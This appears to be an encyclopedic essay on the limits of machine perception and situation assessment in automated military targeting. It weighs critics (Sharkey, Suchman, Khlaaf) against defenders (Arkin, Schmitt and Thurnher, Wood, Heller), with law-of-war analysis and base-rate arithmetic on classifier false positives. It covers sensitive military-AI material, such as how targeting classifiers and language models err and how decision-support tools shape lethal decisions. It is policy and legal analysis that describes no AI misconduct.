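# Perception and Situation Assessment Limits in Automated Military Targeting

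## What a targeting system must perceive and judge

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, classify, rank or attack targets in war, whether or not a person approves each attack. The practice predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that armed forces have so far aimed such weapons mainly at things that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now widening the range of targets and places.

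Some critics hold that machines cannot make the distinctions that the law of war requires, while some defenders hold that machines can make them as well as soldiers do, or better. Others would let machines attack only narrow classes of target in limited settings. Each position is a claim about the chain of tasks that leads from raw sensor data to an attack. The example of a single vehicle illustrates this chain.

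### From sensor data to an attack

A drone films a pickup truck driving along a dirt road outside a contested town. Four people are in the back, and something long is lying across the bed.

The software's first task is detection, which means marking a patch of the image as an object rather than road, shadow or scrub. It then classifies the patch, here as "vehicle" and perhaps "pickup truck". Recognition covers both tasks. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) describes the usual mechanism, in which the software compares patterns in the sensor data with example patterns in memory by finding mathematical relationships in the data. People do not see this way, so the software's mistakes are unlike human ones. In one experiment that Boulanin cites, a change to a photograph that was invisible to the eye switched the software's label from "lion" to "library".

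Identification establishes more than an object's class, for example that a truck is the one that left a certain compound at dawn, or that it belongs to the enemy. NATO doctrine requires the crew to make a positive identification immediately before firing, to confirm that the object in the sights is the one headquarters approved. Tracking maintains that identity from frame to frame. If the truck passes under trees and a similar white pickup comes out on the other side, a tracker that confuses the two will attach everything learned about the first vehicle to the second.

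Situation assessment means establishing what the truck and its passengers are doing, how they relate to the people and places around them, and what is likely to happen next. The long object could be a machine gun or an irrigation pipe. The passengers could be fighters, labourers, or fighters taking a wounded man to a clinic. A truck that speeds up near a checkpoint may be attacking it or carrying a woman in labour. Boulanin reported in 2016 that the best vision software could recognise walking, running and waving but could not determine why a person was running. Software has improved a great deal since then, but recognising an action still does not establish the reason for it.

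Each new feature (the load, the passengers, the route, the hour, the other vehicles) also multiplies the possible explanations, because it combines with all the others. The problem may therefore be computationally intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no machine could finish in useful time.

The last step is to decide whether to attack, wait or leave the truck alone. Armed forces divide this chain differently. NATO's sequence for targets that appear at short notice is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Boulanin lists the tasks that a weapon can automate in using force, from detection through identification, tracking and selection to fire control. Situation assessment is not listed separately, so it must either be part of selection or be omitted.

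### Endsley's three levels

The standard account of situational awareness comes from research on human operators. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, formally defined the concept in a 1995 paper in the journal *Human Factors*. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises her definition as perceiving the elements in a stretch of space and time, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future status.

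In the dirt road example, detection, classification and most of tracking depend on perception, which yields a pickup, four people, a long object, a position and a speed. Situation assessment depends on comprehension, as does identification when the label is an interpretation, such as "hostile", rather than a description, such as "pickup". The decision to attack depends on projection, because a truck that is alone on the road when a missile is launched may be beside a market stall when it hits. Tracking software also does a little projection when it predicts where the truck will be in the next frame, but it calculates this from the truck's motion without considering anyone's plans.

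Errors at one of these levels carry into the levels above. If the software mistakes a pipe for a gun barrel, every later judgement about the truck starts from a false premise. Accuracy at the lower levels doesn't guarantee sound judgement at the higher ones, because a system could label every object in the frame correctly and still have no basis for saying whether the men in the truck are about to attack.

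### What the law requires at the decision

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A pickup is ordinarily a civilian object and becomes a military objective only if its use, purpose or location makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Whether the truck on the road is a military objective therefore depends on its use, which is a matter for situation assessment.

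The system must judge the people in the truck separately from the truck itself. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who fired a mortar last week and is hauling onions today is protected again, unless he has in effect joined an armed group, and lawyers disagree about what counts as joining. Fighters are also protected once they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, so the wounded man on his way to the clinic is not a lawful target even if he was one that morning.

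Proportionality applies even when the truck is a lawful target. It bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no formula for comparing the two. The attacker has to estimate who will be near the truck when the weapon lands and weigh the expected harm to them against the value of destroying this truck at this point in the campaign.

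Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take before and during an attack, such as choosing a smaller weapon or a quieter stretch of road, and calling off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian. One precaution is to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version by Sari of his argument, divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one so characterised. The last part concerns a specific object, since knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

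All these duties fall on people. According to the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), the law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". But a machine can carry out some of the tasks on which a person's compliance depends.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

The Pentagon's definition, which Sari quotes, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that a remotely piloted drone can fall outside the definition because the pilot may make every decision about the target and the use of force.

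Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, automates detection, classification, identification, tracking and the attack itself. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People do the legal characterisation beforehand, when they decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble the library and set how close a match must be. The sequence includes almost no situation assessment. Harpy can operate this way because an enemy air-defence radar, unlike a pickup, is military by nature and can be detected by its transmissions, but the signal does not show who is near the antenna.

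A decision-support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets for people who decide on the attack, and applies no force itself. Boulanin describes an early case, based on press allegations, in which the United States allegedly ran a machine-learning program over the phone metadata (the records of calls, without their content) of 55 million people in Pakistan to find couriers for al-Qaeda. If the account is right, the program automated detection and a form of classification, and produced a list of suspected couriers. People still had to track them down, understand what they were doing and decide on any action. Today's best-known system of this kind is Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Maven, a Pentagon AI targeting programme begun in 2017.

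The two kinds differ in whether the crew or the machine chooses the specific target. In September 2026 the UN expert group agreed on a characterisation based on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a crew can choose a particular formation itself, but leaves the choice to the machine if it names only a category. On that reading, a munition sent against three pickups that the crew has been watching would be striking targets the crew chose, while the same munition sent against "armed pickups in this valley" would be acting as an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the UN wording too broad because it could cover weapons meant only for equipment if falling debris might kill someone. States have not yet agreed on binding rules.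 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that in November they gave the group two more years. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants autonomous weapons limited to objectives that are military by nature.

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the duty to verify must be met for such a weapon. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, so users must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. Sari replies that there is no specific target to verify at activation, so the duty continues until the weapon has found one, and the machine then performs part of it. For Harpy, the two readings differ fairly little in practice, at least in recognising the target. They differ widely for a weapon sent to hunt armed pickups, because nobody at launch has seen the truck, its load or its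 passengers.

### Errors and the base rate

A false positive is a civilian person or object that the system wrongly labels a military target. A false negative is a real target that the system misses. The fraction of a system's alarms that are false depends on its error rates and the base rate, which is the share of true targets among everything the system scans.

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them hostile, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both hostile and civilian vehicles. The 95% is a round number for the arithmetic, not a measured rate for Maven.

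| | Hostile | Civilian | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hostile | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flags, 95 are correct, or about 16%. The classifier has done just what its specification promised, but 5% of 9,900 is a much bigger number than 95% of 100. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

(hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

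which here is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. If half the vehicles were hostile, as they might be on a test range, the same classifier's flags would be right 95% of the time. At the original base rate, raising accuracy to 99% on both kinds would still leave half the flags wrong. For nine flags in ten to be right while the system still catches 95 of the hostile vehicles, it could mislabel only about one civilian vehicle in a thousand.

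False positives become a severe problem when targets are very rare, as in the Pakistani phone search. Among 55 million people, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would put about 55,000 innocent people on the list.

Operators can raise the score required for a flag, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and a missed gun truck may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. They can also require a second check. Running a second classifier of the same quality on the 590 flagged vehicles would raise the share of correct flags to about 78%, but only if its errors were independent of the first classifier's. Two classifiers given the same blurred image of a pipe will tend to make the same mistake.

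The consequences of a 16% success rate depend on how the flags are used. In a decision-support system, the 590 flagged vehicles are a useful shortlist because roughly one in six is hostile, compared with one in a hundred before flagging. The people who review the list then decide whether any of the 495 civilian vehicles on it are attacked. An autonomous weapon with the same classifier and no further check would attack all 495 civilian vehicles along with the 95 hostile ones.

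## The view that machines cannot make the required distinctions

Noel Sharkey and Lucy Suchman have argued for years that machines cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones as the law of war demands. Sharkey specialises in AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Suchman is an anthropologist of technology who spent two decades at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto before moving to Lancaster University. Both want a ban on weapons that independently choose and attack people. Sharkey lists what machines lack, while Suchman examines how soldiers follow rules and asks whether a program could do the same.

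### What robots lack, according to Sharkey

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, accepts that some weapons, such as the Harpy, already discriminate in a weak sense. The Harpy can recognise a hostile radar by its signal but cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or the roof of a school. The signal is the same in both places, so a better library of signals would not help.

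A lawyer could object that an enemy air-defence radar on a school is still a military objective, and that the children below are a matter for proportionality and precautions. On that reading, the Harpy meets the requirement of distinction but fails a different one. On either reading, it correctly identifies the radar but does not detect the children, whose presence is the most important fact about the attack.

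Sharkey then names three things that robots need to comply with the principle of distinction but do not have. The first is adequate sensing. In his view, cameras, infrared sensors, sonar and lasers may be able to show that something is human, but little else. They cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, especially in an insurgency, or recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. Laboratories had software that could match still photographs of faces, but he doubts that it would work on moving people seen from the air, and he notes that British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up.

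This part of Sharkey's case is the most dated. He thought that armed forces might get some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. Suchman reports in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* that in October 2023 Ukrainian technologists confirmed that their drones could identify and target 64 types of Russian military object without an operator. This is the developers' own account, and it covers equipment, so it doesn't establish whether any sensor can identify a fighter who dresses like everyone else in his village.

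Machines also lack a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write as code. A computer can carry out any procedure described in enough detail, but the law does not provide that detail. Sharkey says the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

A program that could recognise every combatant could label everyone else a civilian, so a negative definition does not in itself prevent programming. The difficulty is recognising combatants, because in a war without uniforms their status depends on what they have joined or are doing. Some weapons may not need a definition of civilians at all. A torpedo that attacks only warships of a known class can meet the basic demand of distinction, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes it, without any general test for civilians. Sharkey's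 point about definition therefore applies most strongly to weapons aimed at people.

Sharkey argues that even with perfect sensors, a machine would lack battlefield awareness and common-sense reasoning. A soldier who sees men firing rifles into the air outside a house hung with lights may guess that he is looking at a wedding. His guess depends on knowledge about weddings that sensors do not supply.

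Sharkey also thought that roboticists' vocabulary hid how little of this existed. His main target was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had proposed software to stop armed robots from breaking the law of war. Sharkey called it a "back-end system" because it had no sensors of its own to tell an old woman in a wheelchair from a tank, and relied on systems that others had yet to invent to identify combatants. One of its variables, called "guilt", rose with each violation reported to the machine, and the weapon stopped firing when the variable passed a threshold. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat. He adopted the AI researcher Drew McDermott's suggestion of giving such a function a meaningless name like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

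### The intractability conjecture

In his best-known claim about computation, Sharkey writes that he suspects human-level discrimination with adequate common sense and awareness of the battlefield "may be computationally intractable". He concedes in a footnote that as a scientist he "cannot exclude the notion" that some "black swan event" might change his mind, but adds that nobody can rely on such an event when innocent lives are at stake.

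Sharkey offers no proof of his conjecture about intractability, and he does not say exactly which problem he means. The missing definition matters because intractability is a property of a precisely stated problem, with defined inputs, a defined answer and a measure of size. Mathematicians have proved that some forms of visual search are intractable, but he does not connect his conjecture to those results.

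The phrase "human-level" makes the conjecture harder to defend. Soldiers make these judgements in seconds, with brains of fixed size, so either brains do something that no computer can do, or soldiers rely on shortcuts that usually work well enough. If they rely on shortcuts, a proof that no machine can solve every case exactly would not show that no machine can match a soldier. Sharkey's practical conclusion, however, is about who bears the burden of proof, and it requires a much weaker premise than intractability. He says that "at this point" nobody can count on machines ever to apply distinction as well as human soldiers can, and that no research suggests otherwise.

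Four years later, Suchman (2016) repeated the conjecture in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. She writes that human-level discrimination with adequate common sense "would appear to be computationally intractable". She omits Sharkey's qualifiers, "suspect" and "may be", and his mention of a black swan. Like him, she adds that no evidence or research result suggests otherwise. She cites a 2008 article by Sharkey, which his 2012 paper also cites. Her paper therefore restates Sharkey's conjecture more firmly but does not give it independent support.

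### Suchman's argument from open-ended rules

Suchman makes a separate argument that does not depend on the conjecture. She describes it as empirical, based on more than thirty years of studying AI and how people work with machines. It covers weapons that select as targets people, or buildings and vehicles with people in them. She excludes defensive systems that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uncrewed device, which would exempt a gun like the Phalanx when it fires at missiles.

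The argument starts from the fact that nobody who writes a rule for combat can know the exact conditions in which soldiers will apply it. A standing order at a checkpoint might allow guards to fire on a driver who poses an imminent threat without listing what counts as one, because a list would not cover threats its author had not foreseen. Suchman calls this "strategic vagueness" and regards it as a strength, provided that the people who apply the rule are competent.

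The guard judges on the spot whether the order's condition holds. He sees the car speed up, notices a woman bent double in the back seat, and remembers that the hospital is two streets behind him. Suchman calls this ability to match a rule to an actual situation situational awareness. In her account, the law of war presupposes this ability but cannot fully specify it.

Suchman argues that a machine can act by itself only if its designers have stated in advance, and without ambiguity, the conditions under which it should take each action. The designers therefore have to write down what an order leaves for someone to fill in later. She concludes that distinction is "not translatable into machine executable code", that weapons which depend on such a translation violate the law, and that states should prohibit them.

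She contrasts combat with the factory floor. An assembly-line robot works because engineers have arranged its surroundings to suit its sensors, and its mistakes are not lethal. In war, opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. She also cites the computer scientist David Parnas's distinction between software that meets its specification and software that proves reliable in use.

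Suchman acknowledges that the judgement is getting harder for soldiers too. Irregular war has removed the old markers of who is a combatant and where the battlefield is, networks carry more noise along with more information, and automation leaves less time to think. Her argument requires only that people can still make the judgements the rules leave to them, and she does not measure how well they do so.

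Suchman also does not think that more sensors would close the gap. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), she criticises the military model of situational awareness, including Endsley's version, because it assumes a settled world "out there" for sensors to read. On her account, the model treats ambiguity on the ground "as noise from which a stable and unambiguous signal can be extracted". She argues that military operations help to produce the enemies they are set up to find. This objection is far broader than the one about rules, and it would apply equally to a human analyst using the same categories.

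### Why machine learning does not settle it

In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Suchman anticipated the objection that machine-learning systems infer their own criteria from examples, so programmers no longer have to write rules defining a civilian. She wrote that learning algorithms still need data in specified formats, whereas people in a real situation can take an open-ended range of things into account. A classifier given video frames and a list of labels can only return a label for what is in the frames, while the guard at the checkpoint can walk up to the car, ask a question, or decide that none of the usual descriptions fits.

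Suchman (2025) gave a fuller answer in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, after the Pentagon and the Israeli army had started using machine learning in targeting. The paper examines what engineers call ground truth, the labelled examples from which a system learns and against which they score it. People make those labels. For Maven's first training set, they labelled 150,000 images by hand in 38 categories, one of which was "ISIS pickup truck".

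Suchman said in a March 2026 lecture that anyone can recognise the object as a truck, but its designation as an ISIS truck "is not something that the object itself carries with it" (UT Austin iSchool, *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI*, 2026). The label "ISIS", like "hostile" for the pickup on the dirt road, is a conclusion about the people who use the vehicle. Software that learned to reproduce the labellers' conclusions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, and every test against the same labels would score those mistakes as correct.

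People can mislabel images even when they have time to prepare. Suchman describes an aerial image that Israel's legal team showed to the International Court of Justice, in which a white outline labeled as a hospital contained an armed figure. Forensic Architecture, a London research group, found that the outlined building was a block of homes outside the hospital grounds. People drew that outline, but a system trained on images mislabeled in this way would learn the same error.

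The difficulty grows when a system has to label people. Suchman relies on the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting about Lavender, an Israeli system that learned features associated with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It scored everyone in its population data from 1 to 100 and marked about 37,000 people as probable militants. A feature such as frequent contact with fighters is a proxy for membership, and a fighter's brother, doctor or landlord may share it.

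Suchman uses this to distinguish two meanings of precision. The first is whether a missile hits what its crew aimed at. The second is whether the crew validly identified that thing as a lawful target, which better guidance does not improve. Her examples do not show that valid labels are impossible, however. If troops had captured a truck and found out who was using it, the label would rest on evidence from outside the image. Her argument makes such evidence essential, and it is much easier to obtain for a tank than for a man in a crowd.

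### Claims that stand or fall separately

Sharkey and Suchman reach the same conclusion by way of claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors can find a person but cannot tell a fighter from a civilian | Present technology | Reliable results on people in realistic combat conditions |
| The law offers no definition of "civilian" that could become code | Definition | An agreed test that a program can run, or a weapon that does not need one |
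| Designers would have to specify in advance what the rules leave open | Definition | A system that applies open-ended rules well without such a specification |
| Human-level discrimination may be intractable | Computation | A workable method that matches soldiers, even if it fails on some cases |
| Training labels contain judgements that the image does not support | Definition and data | Independent evidence for each label |

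A much better camera would address the claim about sensors but would not change the law's definition of a civilian. An agreed legal test would not help a weapon that could not detect the facts needed to apply it. Disproving the intractability conjecture would not weaken Suchman's argument about rules, because that argument concerns what designers can write down, not how long a computer takes to process it.

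The legal case for a permanent ban requires showing that machines can never make the required distinctions, but evidence about present technology supports only the claim that they cannot make them yet. Suchman moves between these two claims. In her summary, she expresses "serious doubts" about whether lawful weapons of this kind are feasible. Elsewhere, she calls the problem "at best" unsolved and "at worst" unsolvable, and gives "unsolvable" as her own position. Her evidence is that nobody has shown progress, which better supports the weaker claim.

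### Large AI models in targeting

Large language models are a stronger challenge to the argument about rules than image classifiers were. They accept free text, many also accept images, and their designers do not write out a condition for every action. If asked about the woman in the back of the speeding car, such a model might well suggest that she is in labour. This weakens the claim about specified formats in Suchman's footnote, although a model can still use only what someone has put into it.

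In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson said that the Maven Smart System was using computer vision and Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command had confirmed that it used AI tools but had not named the platform.

Suchman objects that people cannot easily check where generative AI's information came from or how reliable it is, which is especially dangerous when the output designates a threat. Armed forces do not publish the details needed to test their systems, so her article on military “precision” cites predictive policing instead, where an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, found that fewer than 1% of predictions matched reported crimes. The comparison is loose because forecasting where a crime will happen differs from classifying a vehicle already on the screen, though it has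 more in common with predicting what the driver will do next.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the most direct case against these models in Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett (2026), *Key Questions on the Role of Technology*. She argues that they invent facts because they work by probability, and that they are unlikely to solve tasks unlike those in their training data. Such tasks keep arising in war. She says the models' accuracy is often about 50%, but that figure means little without a specific task and model. Her argument about unfamiliar tasks is stronger, but it is an empirical claim that has to be tested again on each new generation of models.

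Khlaaf also rejects the idea that a model can be too unreliable for an autonomous weapon but still good enough to advise. She says the only difference is a human reviewer, who is likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Her conclusion follows if reviewers seldom catch the model's errors, but if they catch most of them, the same model could be tolerable as an adviser and disastrous as a weapon.

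Advice can also change the judgement it is meant to support. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that decision-support systems turn complex, context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds and steer commanders towards the machine's choices. A commander who receives a score of 83 for the pickup has to decide whether 83 is enough, and may never learn that the score came mostly from a long object that could be a pipe. In Suchman's terms, whoever chose the cut-off has settled the open part of the rule in advance.

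Other critics state the original view without Sharkey's hedges. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that autonomous weapons "cannot distinguish between a combatant and a child" because algorithms perceive "patterns, not context". This is too strong as a claim about recognition, since software can often tell an adult from a small child in a clear image. It is more plausible as a claim about legal status. Hehir also raises an objection that would remain even if Sharkey and Suchman were wrong about what machines can do. If machines did learn to tell friend from foe, she argues, governments and terrorists could use the same ability to hunt down chosen individuals or groups.

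## The view that machines can match or surpass soldiers

Defenders of machine targeting begin with how badly people do the job. The roboticist Ronald Arkin calls the current toll of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He does not expect any robot to behave perfectly. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) asks how closely robots without a person's full moral faculties can match human soldiers in following the law of war, and he leaves the answer open.

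### Why a robot might outdo a frightened soldier

Arkin's first reason for optimism is that a robot has no life to protect. A guard who thinks a speeding car may carry a bomb has to decide within seconds, because waiting could kill him. A robot could let the car come closer and keep filming, risking only itself. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller of the University of Copenhagen, takes five more reasons from his essay. Robots feel no fear, hatred or exhaustion. They are not prone to "scenario fulfillment", the habit of ignoring what contradicts one's expectations. Their sensors will eventually far surpass human eyesight, and they can combine information faster and from more sources. A robot in a mixed team could also report soldiers who break the law.

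In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in a case of scenario fulfilment. They believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught law at the US Naval War College, cite the case as evidence that human judgement can be less reliable than instruments under the pressure of combat. The example supports Arkin's point about expectations, but a machine would still have had to work out that the climbing aircraft was an airliner, which an altitude reading alone could not show.

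Training can also build expectations into software. Trabucco and Heller write that a machine will not assume a vehicle is military just because the vehicle is in a combat area. But if half the vehicles in a classifier's training images were hostile, its scores will usually reflect that proportion, and it will flag too many vehicles on a road where only one in a hundred is hostile.

Several of Arkin's reasons favour remote control as much as autonomy. The pilot of a remotely operated drone is in no danger from the speeding car either, and better sensors can inform a human operator as easily as an autonomous weapon. Only the points about emotion, fatigue and expectation count specifically against having a person make the decision. The robot's owner also chooses whether it holds fire. A robot guarding a barracks puts the soldiers inside at risk whenever it waits, and Schmitt and Thurnher note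 that lawyers dispute whether a weapon's own survival counts as a military advantage.

Arkin presents this as a forecast, made "despite the current state of the art". Robots are already faster and stronger than people and better at chess, so Arkin suggests it is not hard to believe that they could also treat us more humanely in battle than we treat each other. Chess is a weak precedent because both players can see every piece and know what it is, while combatants in battle can be hidden or mistaken for civilians.

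Arkin's practical proposals are narrower. He would limit lethal robots to circumstances such as high-intensity war between states, and to specialised missions for which designers can set moral standards in advance. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Room clearing is an odd choice, since a house in a contested town may hold civilians as well as fighters.

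### What the ethical governor takes as given

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe how Arkin's software checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. The robot's planning software proposes an action, ρ, for the situation it faces. The governor then tests whether ρ belongs to P, the set of lethal actions that its ethical constraints permit:

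- if ρ is in P, the robot may carry it out;
- if ρ is not in P, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the robot does not fire.

After the governor blocks an action, it notifies the planning software, which can change the tactic or the whole mission. It also informs the operator which constraint the action might have broken. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the system would also send military lawyers a message for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He gave the finished project to the Pentagon and got "little or no feedback".

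The governor relies on other software to describe the situation. A constraint against firing on ambulances stops a shot only if that software has already labelled the vehicle an ambulance. Sharkey therefore replied that the governor depended on recognition systems nobody had built. Even with flawless rules, the governor would let the robot fire on all 495 civilian vehicles that the classifier wrongly flagged in the earlier example, unless some other constraint blocked the shot.

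Sharkey's reply is weaker against constraints that need no recognition. A governor could enforce a list of forbidden coordinates, or the boundary of a mission area, with little more than a map and a reliable position. Designers could also forbid the robot to fire when the classifier's confidence is below 99%, but this helps only if the classifier is right about as often as its own confidence scores suggest. The remaining question is how often recognition fails where the robot will fight.

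### Weapons that cannot recognise a civilian

Schmitt and Thurnher's main argument does not depend on machines getting better at recognition. They separate rules that ban a weapon outright from rules on how armed forces may use lawful weapons. Biological weapons, for example, are illegal even against enemy troops, while the law allows rifles but forbids soldiers to shoot prisoners with them. On their account, a weapon that is hard to aim is unlawful in itself only if, given its intended use, there are no circumstances in which a force could direct it at lawful targets. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military objective in a city reliably, so launching them at cities was illegal, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

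It follows that even a weapon "completely incapable" of distinguishing civilians from soldiers can be lawful where there are no civilians. Their examples include an attack on a tank formation in a remote part of the desert and an attack on the high seas, far from shipping routes. They add that the force must be able to confine the weapon to the area, through its range or its programming, and arguably to a period of time, because few places stay empty. If civilians may be present, the force must switch on any sensor that would help to distinguish them. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would be illegal in itself if it could not recognise civilians.

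This argument defeats the claim that every weapon unable to recognise civilians is unlawful. Its most doubtful premise is that an empty desert removes the need to distinguish between people. A tank crew can climb out with their hands up, and a weapon that recognises only the shape of a tank may then kill people who are *hors de combat*. The commander also has to establish before launch that the desert is empty and will remain so, which is itself a situation assessment. The argument has nevertheless persuaded people beyond the usual defenders. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics had acknowledged, although he still considers the weapons unethical.

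In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the principle applies to attacks rather than weapons. The person using a bomb must distinguish between combatants and civilians because the bomb cannot. Wood imagines an enemy command post in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door, and stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the post. A small armed drone would reliably recognise combat dress but would sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and would probably kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone and normally must, because the law requires the less harmful of two feasible means.

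A critic could object that the bomb kills a cleaner incidentally, while the drone singles her out and shoots her. Wood answers that in both cases the commander directs the attack at the command post. He says the drone cannot attack anybody because it is not an agent and only executes a process. His answer depends on treating the whole mission as one attack on a building. On the ICRC's reading, each strike is an attack, so the commander would have launched several attacks on civilians, knowing that roughly three to five were likely. Wood also accepts the rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. A soldier who went through the building shooting everyone who might be holding a gun would break that rule. The example also leaves out an infantry raid, which might spare the cleaner.

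Other critics say that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully. Wood replies that a weapon only needs to be predictable enough for a particular mission, and that armed forces can reduce the uncertainty by limiting which targets the weapon may engage and what ammunition it carries. This is persuasive for a missile that homes in on radar signals. He sets aside the hardest version of the objection, which concerns weapons that keep learning, because it relies on a narrower definition of autonomous weapons than his. Even for a classifier that has stopped learning, his answer assumes that the commander knows how often it errs in the town where it will be used and against the enemy it will face, and that rate may differ from one measured elsewhere.

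### Reading acts without reading minds

Sharkey and other critics argue that soldiers need to understand people's intentions to tell fighters from civilians. Heller replied in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that whether someone is a lawful target depends mostly on what they are wearing or doing. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he privately wants to go home, unless he is *hors de combat*. To surrender, he must give a recognised sign, such as laying down his weapon and raising his hands. A civilian who fires at troops loses protection while doing so, whatever his motive. Heller therefore treats many of these judgements as object recognition. He cites a commercial system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people.

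Recognizing goods in product photographs is much easier than recognizing a muddy jacket from the air. Even perfect recognition would leave a gap in the argument, because a visible act can still be ambiguous. A man carrying a crate towards the front may be delivering ammunition or bread. His secret wishes may not matter legally, but the purpose of his action does, and that may depend on facts outside the image.

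The same gap appears in the two scenarios that Trabucco and Heller use to compare machines with soldiers. In the first, an attacker sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating. The attacker must recognise a vehicle, then a truck, then a civilian truck, and finally a load of supplies for civilian construction. The last task differs from the others because bags of cement look the same whether they are going to a school or a bunker.

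The second scenario comes from Afghanistan. Women were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. American soldiers expected an attack and mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the women for men, because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one woman and injured four. Trabucco and Heller break the correct judgement into four tasks: recognising civilian clothes, noticing the lack of a military emblem, recognising grass-cutting, and telling a sickle from a rifle.

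A machine might well have done the last task better than those soldiers did. But the list is short because Trabucco and Heller already knew what the women were doing. A system in the field would have to account for everything else that five bent figures with tools might be doing, including burying a bomb. Their evidence about machines is also weaker than their evidence about people. They cite a security product that identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people pass through a doorway or turnstile, where conditions are very different from those in an Afghan field.

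Heller accepts that people would do better in one case, which he takes from Human Rights Watch. Two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. He concedes that a soldier would be better at recognising the scene as play if the toys look real and the mother shouts nothing to reveal that the children are playing.

For wars without uniforms, Wood suggests a cautious rule that would avoid many such problems. The machine would treat everyone as a civilian until they took a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. This suits Arkin's robot, which can wait. The machine would miss many lookouts and people who phone targets in to a mortar crew, so an army would have to accept more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. The machine would also have to distinguish someone attacking friendly troops from a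 shopkeeper aiming at looters behind them.

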